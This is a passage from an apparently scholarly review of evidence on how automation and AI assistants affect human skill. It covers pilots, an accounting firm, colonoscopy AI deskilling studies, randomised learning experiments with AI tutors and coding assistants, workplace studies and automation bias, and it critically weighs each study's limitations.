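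Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these mental tasks. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots may keep their thinking skills if they stay engaged in supervising the automation. But the pilots who daydreamed may instead have been weaker at navigation to begin with. The study identified which skills were weak, but it could not show that automation had weakened them, because nobody had given these 16 pilots the same test before they spent years in automated cockpits.

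Two other studies found that hand control suffers too. Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010) compared how airline pilots handled an aircraft with how much they had recently flown by hand. They measured how closely the pilots kept to the intended path. They also analysed the pattern of the pilots' control movements, because they thought path measurements alone might miss subtle differences in a large jet. How much pilots had flown by hand very recently was related to how they moved the controls. Bainbridge expected this kind of fine judgement to fade first in a control room.

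In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand, using only basic instrument readings. They grouped the pilots by rank (captain or first officer) and fleet (short-haul or long-haul). Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying hours, hours on the aircraft type or time since initial training.

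The result is evidence against the common assumption that a long career protects a skill, and it supports aviation authorities' rules on recent practice. It is weaker evidence about automation, because long-haul pilots make few landings in a month whether or not the aircraft has an autopilot. Pilots on the two fleets may also have differed in other ways, since they were not randomly assigned to long-haul flying.

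Casner found pilots' hand-flying skills mostly intact, while Haslbeck and Hoermann found them eroded. Both can be right, because Casner's team graded whether pilots flew acceptably, and a pilot can do that while flying less precisely than a colleague with more practice. An approach slightly off the centre line is also less dangerous than an instrument failure that nobody recognises.

The copilots of Air France flight 447, which people often cite as proof that pilots have forgotten how to fly, may never have had the skill to fly by hand at high altitude. They suddenly had to do it without any in-flight training for it. One had about 2,900 flying hours and the other about 6,500, but those hours included very little hand flying at high altitude because airliners normally cruise on autopilot.

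The copilots also never identified the stall, so the accident resembles the errors of thinking in Casner's simulator study as much as a loss of manual flying skill. But several other crews who had spent their careers in much the same kind of cockpit had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and kept control. Lack of practice may have made the accident more likely, but it cannot by itself explain the different outcome.

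### An accounting firm without its software

The accounting case comes from *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023). In November 2016, the researchers began interviewing staff at a firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees, intending to ask about automation in general. Three experienced accountants said they were struggling with a task their software used to do, so the researchers changed their plans. They eventually held 25 interviews with 16 people, including managers and the software's supplier.

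The task was managing fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars, for the firm's clients. A company spreads the cost of these assets over several years, which accountants call depreciation. In this country, accounting and tax rules differ, so an accountant has to calculate depreciation under each and track the gap between the two figures. If nobody adjusts for the gap, it grows each year and becomes hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, and accountants learn mostly by doing the work.

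The firm's accountants did much of this by hand until 2008, when the firm bought a specialised program. The accountants entered the price of each asset and a method of depreciation, and the program calculated the rest. It produced a report laid out like the tax office's form, took account of changes in the law and suggested answers to questions the tax office might ask. It could also show how it had processed the figures. The firm made one accountant the "key user", who went to outside training and was supposed to keep the others informed.

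The program worked very well. Sue (all names are pseudonyms), an accountant with 15 years at the firm and extensive experience with fixed assets, told the researchers that "there was no danger", because the software worked. Another accountant, Amy, remembered tuning out during internal training because the software had already done the thinking.

In 2015 managers decided to put all accounting on one system. They withdrew the program, and its replacement had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The key user, unhappy with the decision, left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why the balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two kinds of depreciation. Amy said they "kind of didn't even know" that the program did this, or that anybody should do it.

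The missing entry could have been a sign that something was wrong, but Amy did not know to expect the entry, so the balance sheet looked complete to her. The firm had to call in consultants from the old program's supplier to trace the differences and correct the tax reports. One client asked how it could still trust the firm's figures.

### Why nobody at the firm had noticed

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a feedback pattern called "shifting the burden", in which a quick remedy relieves a problem but weakens the slower remedy that would have solved it. Their example is drinking coffee for tiredness instead of sleeping better.

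At the firm, the problem was that fixed-asset work was laborious. An accountant could make it easier by practising until it became quick, or by handing it to the program. Either remedy reduces the burden, and with it the pressure to do anything more. The trouble came from a side effect of the second remedy, which worked like this:

1. The program did the work correctly and saved time.
2. The accountants came to assume that all was well. They stopped following how it reached its figures, keeping up with the tax rules and examining its reports.
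3. They forgot some of what they knew and did not learn what was new.
4. Doing the work without the program would now have been harder than before.
5. They therefore needed the program more, and had even less reason to practise.

A second circle involved the managers. The program made the department more productive, and they saw no sign of harm. They encouraged most of the accountants to attend outside training but did not require it, and they did not assess anybody's skill. Because nobody insisted on practice, the accountants practiced less and relied more on the program, and the good results that followed kept the managers reassured.

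The accountants' ignorance didn't show while the program was running, because its reports were correct whether or not the accountants understood them. The tax office used to question the firm's reports routinely, which would have exposed a weak accountant, but the program's reports were so clear that the questions almost stopped. When the office did send a question, an accountant called Mary sometimes pasted in the program's suggested answer.

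Some of the firm's precautions may have helped to hide the loss. The accountants rarely used the program's explanations, but knowing that they could look something up made them more comfortable relying on the program. The key user's training kept knowledge in the department, but one person held most of it. Managers did not know how much of the work the program had been doing. Carol, who ran the unit and knew fixed assets well, discovered the problem when she asked an accountant where some figures in a tax report came from, and the accountant said they came from the program's report.

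The accountants recovered the skill with difficulty. They studied old client files and the program's manual to work out what the program had done, read the tax rules and asked colleagues in other departments. The firm made training compulsory and had them write their own manuals. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving, and the firm was adding some automation back.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues define skill erosion to include skill that a worker never develops. Sue had known the work in depth and lost that knowledge, while Amy and Mary had joined the department around the time the program arrived and never learned the finer points. The result was the same for a manager, but the difference matters to anyone citing the case as evidence of decay, because only some of the accountants had the full skill to lose.

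The evidence also consists mainly of what people remembered after things had gone wrong. Nobody tested the accountants before 2008 or after 2015. The researchers chose the feedback pattern because it fitted the interviews, then asked other accountants whether the model made sense to them. Their agreement makes the model plausible but doesn't show that complacency caused the errors. A confusing new system and the departure of the one person who knew the rules could have caused trouble even in a department that had kept practising. The case does show that a firm can lose the ability to do a task, keep producing correct results for years and discover the loss only when it removes the program. The researchers would have had nothing to study at a firm with the same weakness that was still using the program.

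### Endoscopists on days without AI

Medicine has a routine measure of how well each professional does the work, which the accounting case lacks. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. AI tools analyse the camera's picture during the examination and mark possible growths on the screen.

Hospitals judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But a doctor who finds one adenoma in a patient gets the same credit as a doctor who finds five, and the rate depends on the patients as well as the doctor.

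Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four centres in Poland. All had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The centres began using AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that scheduled its use by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

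The researchers looked back at 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, 795 from roughly the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after.

The 95% confidence interval for this fall of 6.0 percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5, which roughly means that the data fit anything from a small effect to a very large one. The interval accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that the second group of patients had fewer adenomas to find.

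If the fall was real, simple lack of practice probably did not cause it. These doctors had decades of experience, and in the second period they still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI (648, compared with 795 in the period before). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such help become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the image when AI was marking growths. A doctor who has learned to wait for a marker might keep waiting when the AI is off. Such a lapse of attention might disappear much sooner than a lost skill would return.

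### Objections to the Polish study

The patients' median age fell from 62 before the AI arrived to 59 after, and the share who were men rose from 38% to 45%. The age difference matters because the doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the AI's introduction. They also point out that having more men should have raised the detection rate. But they adjusted for age only by dividing patients at 60, and they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

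In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) thought that these adjustments probably left some differences between the patients. This is more likely because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the AI arrived. The suspension let the four centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Patients from the waiting lists may have differed from earlier patients in ways that nobody recorded.

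The results with AI raise the same suspicion. After AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with it. This is also lower than the 28.4% they had found before without it, although the difference could easily be due to chance. In randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points, so the rate should have risen here too. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that those trials exaggerated the benefit, because doctors in the groups without AI may have become worse at finding adenomas through using AI elsewhere. A simpler explanation is that the patients examined after AI was introduced had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rate both with and without AI.

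Zhou also objected that the study lacked withdrawal times. Endoscopists do most of their searching while slowly pulling the camera back out, and those who take longer tend to find more. If the doctors hurried in the second period, they could have missed adenomas without having lost any skill. They were doing more of the colonoscopies that the study counted but had stopped doing screening colonoscopies, so it is unclear whether they had reason to hurry.

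Another objection is that the secondary outcomes did not clearly fall. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy went from 0.54 to 0.43, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a weak reason for doubt, because both that average and the detection rate fell by about a fifth, and the average is a more variable measure. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, is a better reason. It stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. Advanced adenomas and cancers are too rare for the study to rule out a change, but there is no evidence in it that the doctors missed more of them.

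The fall was also uneven. The rate for the 14 male endoscopists went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that chance could easily explain, while the rate for the five women went from 37.5% to 22.4%. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had started highest. Unusually high rates tend to come down by themselves because they are partly due to luck. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and warn that individual doctors did too few colonoscopies for reliable comparisons.

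Two published letters accepted the fall but interpreted it differently. Levartovsky and Kopylov worried that doctors were searching for the AI's markers rather than for growths, and might miss flat growths called serrated lesions, which the study did not count. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors had moved their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel or judging which growths matter. They called this skill reallocation and thought it safe as long as hospitals preserve enough of doctors' ability to work without AI. But the study did not measure those other parts of the job, so it cannot show that patients benefited from the shift.

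In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said that the study generated hypotheses but did not settle them, and that researchers now had to find out whether the effect was real. They agreed that the loss might be greater for serrated lesions. They did not discuss patient mix or withdrawal times, which they had listed as limitations in the original paper.

### Studies that found no decline

Two later publications offer contrary evidence. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 mm.

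For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. Three did better at the end than at the beginning and three did worse. The seven less experienced doctors did not decline significantly either.

The margin of error in the Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors includes a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, which would lower their detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%. A loss as large as the main Polish estimate therefore looks unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one is possible. The Norwegian measure also excludes growths under 5 mm, which an inattentive doctor might be most likely to miss.

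Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because of when they tested the doctors. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, so any bad habit might have had time to fade. The Norwegian doctors may also have paid too little attention to AI to become dependent on it. It did not help the experienced ones find more polyps, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing.

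A Japanese study weakens the first explanation. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a single centre that had installed AI in half its examination rooms. The doctors used AI in some procedures and not in others, much as in Poland, but for three years. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) puts the number of endoscopists at 53. After matching similar patients, the researchers compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without. In the procedures without AI, doctors with high initial detection rates kept improving, and those with low initial rates showed no significant change. If using AI in some procedures quickly makes doctors careless in the rest, their detection rates without AI should have fallen.

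An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring but noted that developers of the AI system were among the researchers. Pedersen and colleagues raise the more basic problem that doctors may improve for many reasons over three years, so ordinary learning could hide a loss of skill caused by AI.

There is also some doubt about whether the matching worked. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors in the Japanese study found more large adenomas and cancers without AI than with it. They suggested that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese researchers replied, in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), that the cancers, 31 without AI and 16 with it, averaged about 2 cm across. A doctor would be unlikely to need AI to see something that size, so they blamed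 unmeasured differences between the patients. That is a reasonable defence of the AI, but it means the matching missed something important, so the comparison is less reassuring about skill.

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of methods for finding bowel cancer early, describes the evidence on deskilling as inconsistent. That is fairer than Lenharo's news report of July 2026, which says evidence suggests that AI is starting to deskill people in medicine and other fields. One colonoscopy study suggests a loss of skill and two do not, and each of the three has a weakness that could have produced its result.

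### What could have caused the losses

To show that automation made experienced workers less skilled, a researcher would need to test them without it, on equally hard work, before and after they started using it, and compare them with similar workers who did not use it. None of these studies did all of that. The table shows how the main ones fall short.

| Study | Evidence on unaided work | Compared with | Main rival explanation |
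|---|---|---|---|
| Casner and colleagues | Graded flights in a simulator | Other skills of the same pilots | The pilots were always weaker at the mental tasks |
| Haslbeck and Hoermann | Precision of an approach flown by hand | Pilots with more recent practice | The two fleets had different kinds of pilots |
| Rinta-Kahila and colleagues | Interviews, and errors after the software's removal | What staff remembered | Some staff never had the skill, and the key user left |
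| Budzyń and colleagues | Adenomas found on days without AI | The same doctors earlier | The patients or the pace of work changed |

The studies of pilots have the best tests, because a simulator can give everyone the same flight. They make a good case that recent practice maintains a skill, and Arthur's review strengthens that case because it covers many kinds of task. Applying this finding to automation is an inference, which is fairly safe where a machine takes the practice away, as the program did at the accounting firm, but much less safe where people still do half the work themselves.

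The Polish study comes closest to testing the same experienced people before and after they used AI, but the patients were different each time. Researchers could remove this difference by asking endoscopists to look for polyps in the same recorded colonoscopies before and after a period of working with AI, and comparing them with colleagues who had not used it. This would separate changes in the doctors' ability to spot polyps from differences between patients. It would not test how well a doctor moves the camera, so it could not replace the randomised crossover trials that Budzyń and colleagues want.

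Such a test could also show how long any loss lasts. The accountants had forgotten rules and procedures, or had never known them, and were still rebuilding that knowledge more than a year after they lost the program. If the endoscopists had stopped searching as carefully, they might recover after only a few days without AI, or after a reminder to look at the whole screen.

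## What beginners learn when AI does part of the work

An endoscopist who has stopped searching carefully may need only a reminder, but a beginner who never learned to search has no earlier skill to return to. Researchers can test this failure to acquire a skill more cleanly than skill decay, because they can teach people something new in an hour, randomly give some of them an AI assistant, and then take it away. Several teams have done this, and their results conflict.

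### Doing well with help and learning

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does during practice, from learning, which is a change that lasts after a delay and under different conditions. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) defines the amount learned as the difference between what a person can do unaided before and after a period of using AI. This measure excludes the quality of work produced with the AI, which can improve even if the person learns nothing. In an experiment with 117 people that Fan summarises, help from ChatGPT improved their essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned.

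Practice that feels hard often teaches more than practice that goes smoothly, a pattern psychologists call desirable difficulties. A learner who has to recall a rule, notice that an answer is wrong and find the mistake practises all three skills. When an AI assistant supplies the answer, the learner struggles less but also misses that practice.

Difficulty helps only if the learner can respond to it. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, also in Fan's review, beginners who received only prompts to reflect on their work often did not act on them. Students' odds of revising were about three times as high when they received direct advice.

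### Fifty-two programmers and an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the work of checking AI. Shen and Tamkin ran it through a research fellowship at the AI company Anthropic. They recruited 52 people who wrote Python at least once a week, nearly all with four or more years of coding experience. None had used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once, so they were beginners at Trio but not at programming.

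The study randomly gave half the participants an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the full solution on request. All participants had instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the other was to retrieve records and handle missing ones. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI on the ideas behind Trio, reading code, and debugging (finding and explaining faults).

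The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. Shen and Tamkin also report the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group was slightly faster on average, but chance could easily explain the difference. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. AI did help people finish. Everyone who had it completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

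The largest gap was in debugging. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding Trio, such as starting an operation without telling the program to wait for it. Fixing such an error requires some understanding of how the library works, and this is plausibly how people learn to find faults. But Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question, so other researchers need to repeat the result. Answering quiz questions about faults is also easier than noticing a fault in a long program that seems to work.

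Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people by how they had used the assistant.

| What they did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
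| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then let the AI write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI find faults or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The seven who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the people without AI. The four who relied on the AI for debugging took longest and learned least, so working fast does not fully explain the poor scores. Typing out the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores.

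Because the programmers chose how to use the assistant, the table can't show that a different approach would have taught them more. A programmer who was curious about Trio might both ask about concepts and remember the answers. The groups are also very small, and the one with the best score had only two people.

### Objections to the experiment

The experiment had only 52 participants, so its estimate is imprecise. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, but a rough calculation from the sample size gives a plausible range of about 0.2 to 1.3, from a small effect to a very large one. Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so the experiment measured what they had picked up within an hour, whereas learning a trade takes months or years.

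In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke accepts that people learn less when they hand a task to AI, but thinks the experiment understates how much time AI saves. About half the AI users spent much of their time retyping code that they could have pasted. He calculates that the other AI users were 25% faster. This is a fair criticism of the finding on speed, but it doesn't explain the low quiz scores, because those who pasted scored as low as those who retyped.

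Goedecke also argues that programmers who learn less from each task might make up for it by doing more tasks. If AI users learned 75% as much per task, as in his example, they would learn as much overall by completing a third more tasks. Lost debugging practice looks harder to make up, because someone who encounters one error per session instead of three needs three times as many sessions to encounter the same number.

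His other objection is that companies pay engineers to deliver working software, not to learn. The participants had no reason to learn Trio either, since they received a flat $150 and were told to finish as fast as they could. The experiment therefore resembles a job with tight deadlines much more than a training course. A company can sensibly prefer speed as long as it doesn't expect the same engineers to catch faults in the AI's code.

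Goedecke points out that GPT-4o was already an old model when the experiment took place. Today's coding agents can do far more of the work without help. Shen and Tamkin expect such agents to reduce learning further, because people would have even less to do. But a newer model might also give better explanations to users who ask for them, so its effect on learning could depend on the user.

### A tutor that gives answers and one that gives hints

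*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that compared two versions of an AI assistant among nearly a thousand students. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the experiment took place over four 90-minute mathematics sessions at a high school in Turkey. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops.

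Each classroom was randomly assigned to one of three groups for the practice period. The first group had only textbooks and notes. The second also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4, and the third had a version of that assistant instructed to give hints but not the answer.

The ordinary assistant raised practice scores by 48%, but its users then scored 17% lower in the exam than students who had only books, averaging about 27 points out of 100 instead of 32. The hint-giving version raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost unchanged, with a margin of error from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 7%. The hints therefore removed most of the harm but had no detectable exam benefit. Judged by practice scores alone, both assistants would have seemed very successful.

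Teachers had also given the hint-giving version correct solutions and notes on common mistakes, whereas the ordinary version answered correctly only 51% of the time when the researchers tested it. Its users might therefore have done badly because it misled them. Bastani and colleagues checked this by looking at exam questions that matched the practice problems on which its reasoning often failed. Its users' losses on those questions were not detectably larger than on other questions. Students' most common message to the assistant was "What is the answer?", and the researchers concluded that they had used it as a crutch.

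The students who had used the ordinary assistant didn't think they had learned less than the others. Beginners who cannot see a gap in their knowledge are unlikely to ask for more practice.

### Students who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite effect. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. They ran two computer labs at the same time and randomly chose which one allowed students to use AI.

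On a test taken without AI right after the labs, students from the ordinary labs answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, and students from the AI labs scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later, the students from the AI labs were still 3.9 points ahead, though this gap is less certain (p = 0.068). Graders also gave somewhat higher marks to the unaided essays that the AI-lab students wrote that day, but this difference is similarly uncertain.

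The immediate result is flawed because more students from the AI labs broke the rules on the first test. Leaving out those who admitted it cuts the gain from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, so that result is more trustworthy, even though its estimate is less precise.

Most users treated the AI as a tutor and asked it to explain things, and students in the AI labs spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. Some students had the AI write for them instead. Their first essays received much higher marks than those of students without AI, but a week later the essays they wrote without it were no better. Only about six students used the AI only for writing, so the contrast is weak evidence by itself.

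Contractor and Reyes also found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on unaided tests across 14 other experiments with AI tools. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, report a gain among 334 university students preparing for an exam. The experiment with the programmers is therefore not typical of the field, in which many tools have teaching safeguards.

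But the Middlebury students had little else to do in the lab, and both groups studied for about the same time. At home, students can use AI to finish sooner. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used records from a commercial mathematics platform, which Fan puts at 3.2 million interactions. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the problems that AI could easily solve. They then did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered, and better on unsupervised ones, where they could have used AI. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so something else may have changed in the same years, but it is hard to see what besides supervision would make scores fall on one kind of test and rise on the other.

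Fan describes a trial by André Barcaui in which 120 students studied either with a chatbot or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. In the largest, people took a short test on fractions and then worked through 11 harder problems. Some, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-5 that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant, and everyone did three more problems alone. Those who had used the assistant solved 71% of these problems, compared with 77% for the rest.

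An earlier experiment had found a much larger gap, 57% in the AI group against 74% in the other. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. Weak participants could pass this test with the AI's help, so the AI group probably kept more of them. The larger experiment avoided this by testing people beforehand. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found 76% against 89%.

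The people who lost the assistant also skipped more problems, 8% compared with 1% in the reading experiment, although in the largest experiment the difference could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that people get used to instant answers, which makes ordinary effort feel slow. Most of these adults could already do simple fractions, and a session of about 15 minutes can hardly have erased that skill. A loss of patience or less warm-up practice seems more likely. Their pay didn't depend on correct answers. Nobody tested them the next day, so the effect might have been gone by then.

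Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 people logic puzzles and varied the penalty for getting help. Each request revealed where one object belonged and deducted a fraction of a point. Between unaided rounds at the start and end, people who had no help available improved by 1.95 correct placements a minute, those with a high penalty by 1.66, and those with a low penalty by 1.32. This is the order one would expect if easy help replaces practice, but the difference between the largest and smallest gains is small enough that chance could explain it.

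### Why the experiments disagree

The table compares people's unaided scores after practising with or without AI. The last column gives the difference in scores, measured in standard deviations so that tests of different difficulty are roughly comparable.

| Experiment | What people had reason to do | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Finish quickly for a flat fee | 67% | 50% | −0.74 |
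| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary assistant | Earn marks in practice and exam | 32% | 27% | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, hints | Earn marks in practice and exam | 32% | 32% | −0.01 |
| Contractor and Reyes, a week later | Learn the topic, with prize-draw tickets for good results | 50% | 54% | +0.21 |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions with pretest | Try their best for a flat fee | 77% | 71% | −0.20 |
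| Liu and colleagues, reading | Try their best for a flat fee | 89% | 76% | −0.42 |

Motivation probably explains part of the pattern. The undergraduates knew their main task was to learn, while the programmers had been told to hurry. But the Turkish students' exam marks counted towards their grades, and they still did worse after using the ordinary assistant. Perhaps they expected the practice to help and didn't notice it hadn't.

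The kind of skill may matter more. Reading a good explanation of carbon capture covers much of what a test on it will ask, but reading the solution to a fraction problem gives no practice in solving one. If so, AI should help beginners most when they need to know facts and harm them most when they need to practise a procedure. Debugging and searching a bowel for growths both seem to need that practice. This is a guess, because none of these experiments compared the two kinds of skill directly.

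How people use the assistant also seems to matter, and the evidence includes experiments as well as studies of habits people chose themselves. Contractor and Reyes reviewed six experiments in which all learners had the same tool, but some were steered towards using it as a tutor, for example by withholding answers or requiring notes. In four, the steered learners scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. In the other two, the steering made no detectable difference.

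AI can also assess a learner's own attempt. Fan describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. The AI did part of the teacher's job, but the learners still did the work themselves. Fan cautions that even these trials randomise only the tool or the feedback, not how learners respond to it. A learner can ignore a hint or think hard about a ready-made answer.

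### Learning on the job

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents over a period of months as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. With it, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced agents became faster and better, while the most experienced became slightly faster but did slightly lower-quality work.

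The assistant sometimes broke down, which let the researchers see how agents performed without it. Yao (2026) notes in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that during these outages, agents who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they first received it. They had apparently learned something from its suggestions.

A call centre may be a good place to learn with an AI assistant. Agents still conduct the conversation, decide whether each suggestion fits, and soon see how the customer responds. These are close to Kahneman and Klein's conditions for developing intuition. But the company did not assign the assistant at random, and agents also gain ordinary experience over the months, which could explain some of the improvement. Handling chats faster also does not show that agents can recognise a wrong suggestion.

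*Generative AI in Action* (2026) did randomly assign access to a similar assistant among customer service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba. Customer ratings rose for agents who started with the lowest ratings and fell for those who started with the highest. These ratings measure performance with the tool, and the paper leaves long-run learning and deskilling to later research.

The results for beginners are less encouraging in skilled professional work. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues in which practising patent lawyers drafted documents with or without AI. The AI improved the drafts. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who had not, but junior lawyers showed no average gain. Compared with juniors who had not used AI, more of those who had used it did well and more did badly. The researchers thought that AI had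 sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. The seniors may have known enough to learn from the AI's drafts.

Yao's own, longer study follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for its likely traces, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries. After ChatGPT's release, each standard deviation increase in these traces was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, by about 6% of the average gain. Users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI showed no clear slowdown, perhaps because the contests select people who use AI without giving up practice. However, programmers who became more careful could leave the same traces without using AI.

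### Whether beginners still get the work

Everyone in these studies at least had a task to practise on. Trainee surgeons lost theirs when the robot made their help unnecessary, and employers might similarly stop hiring juniors if AI can do the work juniors used to do. Fan cites economic models in which automating entry-level tasks removes the way juniors acquire tacit skill. This can happen even if AI takes over only the simpler tasks and doesn't replace juniors entirely.

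Fan also cites early evidence, from Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) and from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), that junior hiring has declined at firms that adopt AI. One might have expected the opposite from the call-centre results, because an assistant that helps inexperienced workers most makes them better value, and a firm might hire more of them. Whether firms hire more or fewer juniors probably depends on whether the AI helps them do the job or does it without them.

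A fall in junior hiring at these firms could also have causes other than AI. A firm that needs to cut costs might adopt AI and freeze hiring for the same reason. A firm that hired heavily a few years ago may need few new juniors now. Any hiring freeze tends to affect beginners most, because most of them have not yet been hired. Managers may also hire fewer juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon, whether or not it can yet. Comparing jobs that AI can do with jobs that it can't, within the same firm, would rule out some of these explanations, though not the last.

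Even if AI did cause a fall in the hiring of beginners, that would not show that anyone had failed to learn, since people turned away by one firm may learn the trade at another. If they don't, the shortage of experienced reviewers will appear only years later. Testing how well current staff work without AI can't reveal it, because those tests leave out the people who were never hired.

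## Whether experts catch the errors of automated systems

An organisation with experienced reviewers still needs them to use their skill while the automated system is running. A reviewer who could find a fault alone may miss it when an automated aid does not flag it, or may abandon a correct judgement because the aid gives a different answer. Researchers can measure this by giving people an aid that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they notice its errors.

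### Two ways an aid misleads people

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation bias, in which people miss what an aid does not flag or follow its wrong advice. They found the bias in both experts and beginners, and in both teams and individuals, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. They also reviewed complacency, in which people check an automated system less than they should. This happens when other tasks compete for their attention, and simple practice does not cure it. Attention plays a central role in both problems, which helps explain why experts have them too, since a radiologist cannot recognise a tumour in a part of the image she has not examined.

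People who only monitor a system can also lose track of what is happening. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, and then made the system fail. People who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was that people were passively receiving information instead of working out the situation themselves. This differs from losing skill, because a person can lose track within minutes and recover by taking part again.

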